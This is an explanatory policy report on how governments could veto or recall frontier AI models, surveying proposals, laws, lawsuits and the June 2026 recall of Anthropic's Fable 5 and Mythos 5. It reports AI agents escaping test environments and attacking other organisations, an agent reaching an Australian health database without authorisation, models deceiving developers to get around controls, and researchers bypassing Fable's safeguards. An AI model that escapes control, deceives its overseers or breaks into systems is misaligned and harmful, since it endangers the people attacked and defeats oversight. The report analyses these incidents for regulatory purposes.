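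Amodei would accept either a government agency or authorised private bodies as evaluators. For the private version, he points to an idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Hadfield and Clark, who both listed AI companies among their affiliations. Besides testing, their private regulators would write rules, monitor companies and fine those that broke the rules. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, license the private regulators that could deliver them, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that didn't. Every company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but could switch to another.

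Private regulators would compete to invent cheaper and better ways of checking AI. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would ever have the incentive or the support to do this. The regulators couldn't compete by being lax, because each would have to meet the government's targets to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this could fail. With only two or three companies to regulate, there may not be enough business to support several regulators. Governments have also neglected this kind of oversight before. Nobody in government formally supervised the credit rating agencies whose errors contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

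A worse problem with catastrophic risks is that the government would probably have no results to measure, whereas a city can count car crashes. Suppose one private regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 1% chance. After ten years, the first regulator would have a 99% chance of a spotless record and the second a 90% chance, so the government would probably renew both licences. It could judge the regulators by their methods instead, but that would require the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

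*Certified Safe* would keep the work inside government. A board of officials and independent experts would oversee each model, with full access to its weights. The agency would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, preferably without saying in advance which ones, and develop its own private tests. Volkswagen's emissions fraud is one reason for the secrecy. The company put software in 11 million vehicles that reduced diesel emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving, and it misled regulators until an employee told them the truth in August 2015. An AI developer could similarly submit one model and secretly deploy another. *Certified Safe* lists this among the problems that need much more work before approval could succeed.

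### Who has to prove what?

A developer seeking approval has to show that its product is safe. For aircraft, that means meeting a long list of specific requirements, such as that emergency lights stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator draw up a similar list for each AI model and that the developer suggest a test for each item. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list, or how to show that a model meets each requirement.

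A looser alternative is the safety case, a structured argument by the developer that its model is safe enough, with evidence for each step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in safety cases and notes that some EU rules already require companies to give their reasons for deploying a model. A safety case can address dangers that a checklist doesn't cover, but the regulator has to judge an argument written by the people who know the most about the model and have the most to gain from its release.

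Under Anthropic's main option, the developer doesn't have to prove that its model is safe, and the agency doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. The agency has to show that one of four violations has occurred:

1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
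4. The developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its deployed models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their safeguards.

The first three are about procedure. They are much easier to establish than danger, so an agency would probably rely on them most. This avoids the problem that nobody can currently prove a highly capable model safe, because the agency only has to ask whether a competent outsider examined it properly.

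It also gives evaluators a lot of power. One of the framework's optional safeguards would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could then issue an order against a developer with a clean report only if it found fault with the evaluator or the process. That would protect developers from officials with a grudge. But if an intelligence service learned that a foreign hacking group had found a way around a model's safeguards, the agency couldn't use that knowledge until an evaluator or the developer reached the same conclusion.

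The fourth violation depends on the word "significant", which the framework doesn't quantify. A rocket company, by contrast, must keep expected casualties below 1 in 10,000 per launch. Two honest evaluators could agree that a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and disagree about whether that was significant. Since their finding can trigger a ban, a legislature should give them at least a rough number.

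### What happens if the agency says nothing?

Under Anthropic's framework, developers would not have to apply for approval, so a release would go ahead if the government said nothing. Developers would publish a safety document with each major release and a wider risk report at least every six months, and the outside evaluator would review the latest risk report. The timing is looser than the comparison with aeroplanes suggests, because that review is not tied to a launch date. A developer could release a far more capable model two months after one risk report and wait another four months to publish the next. A government that wanted outside testing before release would have to add that requirement.

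In *Certified Safe* silence means no, and the developer needs an answer several times:

1. The developer reports how many operations it plans to use. Above 10²⁶, the rest of the process applies.
2. Before training, it submits the model's design, its security measures, and forecasts of how capable the model will be at several points during training. The regulator decides whether training may start.
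3. During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model against those forecasts. If the model is much more capable than expected, the regulator can demand tighter security or pause the training. Meanwhile the two sides agree on the safety requirements and the tests.
4. After training, the developer runs the tests, and the regulator checks the results and decides whether to allow deployment.
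5. After release, the developer reports incidents and the regulator inspects. It can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke its approval.

This gives the government several chances to stop a project before anyone gets hurt, but also to delay one for no good reason. To save time, *Certified Safe* proposes settling the requirements while the model is still training, which takes months anyway. The final review could still be slow. If it took ten months, the time the FDA allows itself for an ordinary drug, developers would often have replaced a model before the regulator approved it.

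A fixed deadline would limit the delay, but legislators would still have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. They could choose a different default for each kind of release. For example, the law could let the developer offer the model from its own servers, where a later order could still block it, but not publish the weights. An overworked agency could then correct most of its mistakes.

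The framework gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, which is a long time if criminals are using a stolen model. The October bill would give evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. In July, members of the House introduced a separate "kill switch" bill for emergencies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain situations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill, which followed a cyber incident involving an OpenAI model, would also let the government restrict a model without shutting it down (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

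### What can the agency order, and who can overrule it?

Anthropic lists three remedies. The agency could seek fines for deploying models with badly controlled risks. It could prohibit the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict access to models already in use.

The middle remedy works well against a company that hasn't filed its reports, because the company can fix the problem in a week and then launch. It does nothing about a dangerous model that is already on sale, so the agency would need the third remedy and would have to argue that the case is extreme. An order to restrict a model can still be fairly mild. The agency might limit the model to customers the developer has checked, or make the developer turn off the tools that let it run commands, and most people could keep using it for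 ordinary work. *Certified Safe* similarly lets a developer whose model fails one requirement apply to deploy it more narrowly, which may be quicker than retraining it and repeating many of the tests.

The framework would leave liability in place, so a developer that complied with every rule could still be sued. That fits Guerreiro and colleagues' finding that a veto alone gives developers too little reason to choose safer designs.

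In June, Anthropic described two ways to involve the courts. The agency could issue an order that the developer could challenge in a fast-tracked case, or the agency could be required to sue first. Anthropic's October bill takes the second approach. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, only a federal judge in the District of Columbia could grant one, and no other department or official could suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt dangerous deployments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

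Congress would also have to decide whether a federal veto replaces state laws. In June, Anthropic wrote that it should do so only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the specific functions Congress took over. Its October bill would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft combining a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies would override state AI laws too. Overriding state laws would save companies from conflicting demands, but it would also remove the regulators who might act if the federal agency didn't.

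### One model under three designs

Suppose a developer is ten days from launching a model called Kestrel, which it will run on its own servers. An independent evaluator reports that testers often got past Kestrel's safeguards, and that the model then broke into most of the simulated hospital networks they gave it. The evaluator concludes that Kestrel poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

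If the evaluator is right, criminals will use Kestrel to do $100 million of damage a day. If the evaluator is wrong, perhaps because the simulated networks were much easier to attack than real ones, Kestrel is harmless and each day off the market costs the public $20 million in lost benefits. The example assumes for now that the last person to decide gets the answer right. Day 0 is the day of the report, and all the figures are invented.

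| Design | Who decides, and when? | Cost if the evaluator is right | Cost if the evaluator is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The agency, on day 60, with Kestrel off the market until then | Nothing | 50 days without Kestrel, $1 billion |
| Agency order after a listed violation | The agency issues an order on day 20, and a court hears the appeal by day 50 | 10 days of attacks, $1 billion | 30 days without Kestrel, $600 million |
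| Court injunction | A judge, on day 50 | 40 days of attacks, $4 billion | Nothing |

If the evaluator is right with probability *p*, the expected cost in billions of dollars is 1 − *p* for approval, *p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) for the agency order, and 4*p* for the injunction. The injunction is cheapest if *p* is below about 17%, the agency order if *p* is between about 17% and 29%, and approval if *p* is above about 29%. A competent evaluator who has watched the model break into hospital networks is probably right more than 29% of the time, so approval would be the best design for Kestrel.

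The case against requiring approval is that it delays models even when their evaluators find nothing wrong. If ten harmless models a year each waited 50 extra days, the public would lose $10 billion, which is more than an injunction would cost in Kestrel's case even if the evaluator was certainly right. Under either of the other designs, those models would launch on time. An approval agency could avoid most of the loss by clearing models with good reports within a few days, but then it would have to trust the evaluators.

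The final decision can also be wrong. If Kestrel is dangerous and the agency approves it on day 60, or a judge refuses to block it on day 50, the damage continues at $100 million a day until someone gathers enough evidence to reopen the case. If Kestrel is harmless and a court upholds an order against it, the loss is $20 million a day, and the developer has every reason to keep challenging the order.

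Emergency powers make the court design much more like the agency order. If the agency used Anthropic's suggested provisional order on day 20 and the judge ruled on day 50, the costs would be the same as in the table's middle row. The remaining difference is that the agency must win in court to keep a provisional order in force, whereas the developer must win an appeal to lift an ordinary agency order. This matters most to small developers, because a large company can easily afford to appeal.

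If the developer were publishing Kestrel's weights instead, an order on day 20 or an injunction on day 50 would come too late to stop copies from spreading. Requiring approval before release would still work. A judge could prevent the release only by ruling within ten days of the evaluator's report, when the developer would have had little time to answer the evidence.

The Commerce Department might lose the case under the October bill even if the evaluator was right. It would have to persuade the judge that the risk was imminent and exceeded $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Kestrel's damage would pass $1 billion ten days after launch, but it would come from hundreds of separate break-ins, and the developer would argue that no single attack came near the limit.

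## Which governments can already block an AI model by law?

A government that wanted to stop Kestrel today would need a law that already exists. China has one that requires permission before a chatbot reaches the public, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer withdraw a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that contain no such power, and Congress has passed no law for the purpose. (In June the US government relied on export controls instead.)

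| Law | What can officials stop, and when? | Who decides? | On what finding? | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | Public services, before launch | The internet regulator | The service hasn't passed a security assessment | Yes, routinely |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | General-purpose models, after release | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No |
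| EU privacy law | Use of residents' personal data, usually after release | National privacy regulators | A breach of privacy law | Yes, against ChatGPT and DeepSeek |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Conduct that breaks the act | Science ministry | A violation | No known case |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Frontier models, before or after release | A court, at the attorney general's request | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | No, legislators removed the ban in March 2026 |
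| California's and Illinois's laws, and New York's final law | Nothing, though the state can seek fines | Nobody | None | No |

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They cover services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only internally. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials apply this requirement to nearly every public chatbot.

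"Filing" works much more like approval than like sending in a form. The provider tests its own service and sends the results to a provincial office, which tries the service out. The national regulator then decides whether to issue a filing number, and the provider can't legally launch without one.

A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for. Eight come under the heading of "core socialist values", which covers subversion and separatism but also terrorism and pornography. The others include discrimination, theft of business secrets, invasion of privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The main tests work like this:

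1. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
2. It also asks questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
3. It asks harmless questions on touchy subjects, such as Chinese history and the political system. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a provider can't pass by making a chatbot that won't discuss anything.

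These pass marks make sense if the worst outcome is an answer that embarrasses the government or insults somebody, but they are far too loose for requests about weapons. If a model answers 5% of the questions it should refuse, an attacker who tries twenty wordings of a request has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success.

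The 2024 standard tells providers to watch for long-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone make malware or biological weapons, but it sets no test for these dangers. The national standard that replaced it in November 2025 takes the same general approach. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control at more length, but companies don't have to follow it. The filing system therefore mostly controls content, with some consumer protection. Kestrel could probably get a filing number by handling political questions well, even though it can break into hospital networks.

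The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. It doesn't publish its refusals, so outsiders can't calculate how often it rejects a service. It also acts against services that skip the process. In June 2025, it said the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included unfiled services, had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other AI products.

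### What the EU can ban, check or withdraw

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Since February 2025, for example, employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The act also requires checks before "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, can be sold. For most of these systems, the company does the checking itself. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but as of May 2026 the EU was preparing to delay them to as late as December 2027 (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

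Neither set of rules would restrict Kestrel much, because both depend on what a system is used for. A general-purpose model doesn't become high-risk just because a criminal could use it to hack a hospital.

Article 93 deals with the models themselves. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request a developer to do three kinds of thing "where necessary and appropriate":

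- comply with certain duties under the act, such as documenting the model;
- reduce a danger, if an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission must carry out an evaluation before requesting the mildest measure against a danger, but the clause on withdrawal doesn't mention one. The Commission would want an evaluation anyway, because EU courts would ask whether a withdrawal was proportionate. Before requesting any measure, it can open a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.

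The Commission's power to "request" a recall sounds weak, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Even a fine that size may not be enough to force a company to comply. Suppose a company sells €40 billion worth of services a year, including €10 billion from a model that the Commission wants withdrawn. The maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, much less than the model's annual sales. The company might well comply anyway, because openly defying the Commission would invite more cases against it.

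The European Commission says its power to request the withdrawal or recall of an AI model, under Article 93 of the AI Act, applies from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that summer with a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes to Article 93.

So far the Commission has only requested information. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and went to developers that included some of the most advanced. The other covered copyright and training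 data, and went to more than 30 companies.

In October the Commission also wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

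These incidents expose a gap in the act. They happened during testing, and some lawyers think the act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the rules during testing, but said the act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could investigate an escape but couldn't inspect a test and stop it before the model escaped.

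Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but they don't need its approval to release it. Many have signed a code of practice that commits them to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the AI Office did nothing about Kestrel, the release would go ahead. The office might do nothing because it has few people qualified to assess frontier models. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office's staff for supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030.

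### Blocking a chatbot with privacy law

European officials have already forced a chatbot offline without using the AI Act. In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on the data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

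Economists could measure the effects of Italy's block because Italy acted alone. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. A national block on a hosted model can therefore take effect immediately and still let some users get around it, at least while the developer keeps serving other countries.

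Privacy law is poorly suited to addressing catastrophic risk. It protects the people whose data a company uses, many of whom are third parties, but a company can fully correct a privacy violation and still have a model that helps someone build a weapon.

South Korea has also used privacy law in this way. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 on the privacy regulator's advice, and resumed them in April. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and the science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. But the maximum penalty for ignoring the order is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is probably too small to make a frontier developer withdraw a model. The government has also said it won't impose fines for at least a year.

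Britain has some of the best government testers of AI models but little legal power to act on what they find. The AI Security Institute examines models by agreement with their developers and can't order anyone to hold one back. The media regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to have a website blocked under the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers some chatbots but is mainly about illegal content and material that harms children. If the institute found that Kestrel could break into hospitals, it could warn the hospitals and try to persuade the developer to hold the model back.

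### How New York lost its ban

The strongest American attempt at a veto was in New York, where the state legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in June 2025. Under the heading "Transparency requirements", the bill forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled in certain ways.

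The attorney general could have sued for a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and asked a judge for an injunction blocking the model's deployment.

Such a case would have been hard to win because nobody had defined an "unreasonable" risk of catastrophe and the developer would have held most of the evidence. Unless it involved chemical, biological or similar weapons, critical harm also had to come from a model committing a crime with no meaningful human intervention. If a criminal typed one instruction and Kestrel did the rest, the two sides could have disputed whether that instruction counted as meaningful intervention.

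Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*). It removed the ban on deployment and the duty to hire an outside auditor every year (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and delayed enforcement until January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

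The amended text from the New York State Senate now mostly requires developers to publish and report information. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer that discovers such a model must tell the state, but the law no longer forbids releasing it. The text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a rule triggered by deployment would not cover use by the developer's own staff.

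### California and Illinois

New York copied the approach of California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. California had similarly retreated a year earlier, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's October bill uses the same thresholds. Developers covered by SB 53 must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

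The law requires a developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it. If the framework rules out releasing a model above some level of danger, the company breaks the law by releasing one. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but not much. California can collect at most $1 million per violation. A developer can also change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so a company that had Kestrel ready to sell could loosen its framework first.

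Illinois enacted a third law of this kind, SB 315, in early July 2026, and restored the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, a year after most of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The framework must also address risks from models that a company uses only internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so in that respect the law covers more than a rule about public release would.

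But the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, not whether its model is safe. A developer could identify a serious danger, describe it accurately, follow a lenient framework and still pass. If it fails, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The audit would still help a future regulator, because someone outside the company would already have examined its records.

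### Bills in Congress

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangers such as loss of control and use in weapons. Developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over whatever the department asked for, including the weights. Anyone who deployed such a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

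The bill would keep an untested model off the market, but it doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so it isn't approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. It leaves any power to refuse a release to later legislation, and would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year.

Two House bills from 2026, the "kill switch" bill and the FRONTIER Act, go further and would let officials halt or restrict dangerous models. Anthropic and a group in the Senate have also circulated drafts with blocking powers. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a milder approach in September, with an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A year of such fines for one violation would total about $91 million, which a frontier developer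 could treat as a cost of doing business.

None of these proposals was law when Democrats won both houses in November. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, will have to be reintroduced. Their chances of passing have probably improved. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Democrats have stressed the need for regulation, while President Trump has mostly left safety to the companies, though he has expressed some openness to more guardrails. He could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

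### Asking a judge to stop development

Some states and private groups are trying to use older laws to block AI models. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children and other users. On 28 September, it asked the court to halt the company's model development (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. No court ordered the pause, so OpenAI can decide when the safeguards are sufficient.

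Eight other attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The attorneys general want penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Nobody can currently prove that, so granting the order as written would in effect ban such models.

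On 12 November, four nonprofits asked for something broader. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to stop them from developing or deploying new frontier models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute that lets judges prohibit unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

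- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs first have to show that they can sue. California requires private plaintiffs under this statute to have lost money or property, and these groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI's harms. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case is stronger than it looks.

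Their evidence comes largely from the companies. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That is close to an admission that the company could not pay the damages a court would award. The complaint also describes actual incidents, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

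The hacking claim has the firmest legal basis because breaking into computers is already a crime. But computer crime laws generally require someone to act knowingly, and the companies will say that nobody meant the agents to escape. No statute forbids building artificial general intelligence, so the claim against building it depends on the judge finding the practice unfair or a public nuisance, and courts are wary of forbidding a nuisance before it happens.

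*Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) weakens another argument the companies may make, that California settled the matter with SB 53 by choosing disclosure over a ban. The state's supreme court held in that case that a law protects a business practice from this kind of suit only if it permits the practice, and that failing to forbid it isn't enough. SB 53 contains no provision permitting companies to release dangerous models.

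Bot Mutiny had found no ruling as of 13 November. A judge who agreed with the plaintiffs would have to write an order, and decide which models count as new and what would end the freeze, without a regulator's staff or technical knowledge. The order would bind only the defendants and would stop their harmless models along with their dangerous ones.

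## What happened when the United States took two AI models offline in June 2026?

No American law gives an official the job of approving AI models, but in June 2026 the US government used an export law to take two of them off the market. It had tried persuasion first. In early April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave it to a few dozen partners in Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems. When the company then wanted to add about 70 organisations, the White House opposed the plan, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new partners with officials, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*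 (2026) reported.

The government and Anthropic were already in court. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, after the two failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's models. Other agencies were testing Mythos at the same time.

### An executive order that disclaims licensing

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House had seemed ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, and had even invited AI executives, before it abruptly postponed the event, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system:

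1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities.
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait considerably longer.

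The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance". White House officials later cited the order as proof that companies need no permission. But the disclaimer covers only that section. Agencies can still use powers from other laws, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Amodei published his call for a government veto the next day.

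That Friday, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

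### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The department usually lists controlled items in public regulations, but it can also notify a single company by private "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China have received such letters fairly regularly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that they understood the June order to be one of these letters (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

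A company that needs a licence must stop until it has one, so officials can halt a product without ruling on it. The law also treats sharing controlled technology with a Canadian engineer in Ohio as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because that would have missed foreign nationals living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and even a good check might not have been enough. If 100 million foreigners had tried to use Fable and the check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, 100,000 people would have gained illegal access. Export law allows fines for violations, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful ones. So Anthropic shut down both models for everyone. It later changed its privacy policy to say it might collect customers' nationality, according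 to the law firm HSF Kramer. That information might let it keep serving Americans under a similar order.

The Commerce Department has no general power to stop an American company from selling software to Americans. Its order had that effect because Anthropic couldn't separate its American customers from the rest. It is unclear whether officials foresaw this.

Even the order's application to foreigners is legally doubtful. The members of Congress cited a regulation that lets the department block exports that might serve military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. An order against every foreign national goes far beyond that, and they asked for the facts that would justify it. They also asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it restricts an "emerging technology". The department had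 also advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet isn't in itself an export, because the provider sends the customer no software or technology. Anthropic could have argued that the same reasoning applied to Fable, because its users received only answers.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so it never put these arguments to a judge. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, did sue, according to HSF Kramer.

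### How serious was the bypass?

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, though it also develops competing models.

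Officials had a sensible reason to worry about any bypass of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says people can find and exploit flaws more effectively with Mythos 5 than with any other model. Fable is the same model with more safeguards, so someone who got past all of them would have something close to Mythos 5.

Anthropic said its safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the researchers had got into this margin without reaching the dangerous abilities behind it. When the company tested older and weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company also argued that nobody can currently build safeguards that are impossible to bypass, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases.

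Anthropic ran these tests itself and had every reason to want this result. But cybersecurity experts outside the company made a similar case in *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), more than 40 people had signed by the Sunday evening, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The total later passed 100. The signatories wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and even a Chinese model could reproduce the results, and that a model has to spot insecure code in order to write secure code.

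The signatories mainly objected that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Chinese developers publish models that are only months behind the best American ones, so attackers had alternatives, while security teams had lost their best tool for repairing old software. If the signatories were right, keeping Fable off the market prevented very little harm.

That argument is weaker for Mythos 5. The experts said in their letter that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at these tasks, but Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully automatic attacks. But only vetted partners had Mythos 5, and the reported bypass was of Fable. The government has never publicly explained why the order had to cover both models.

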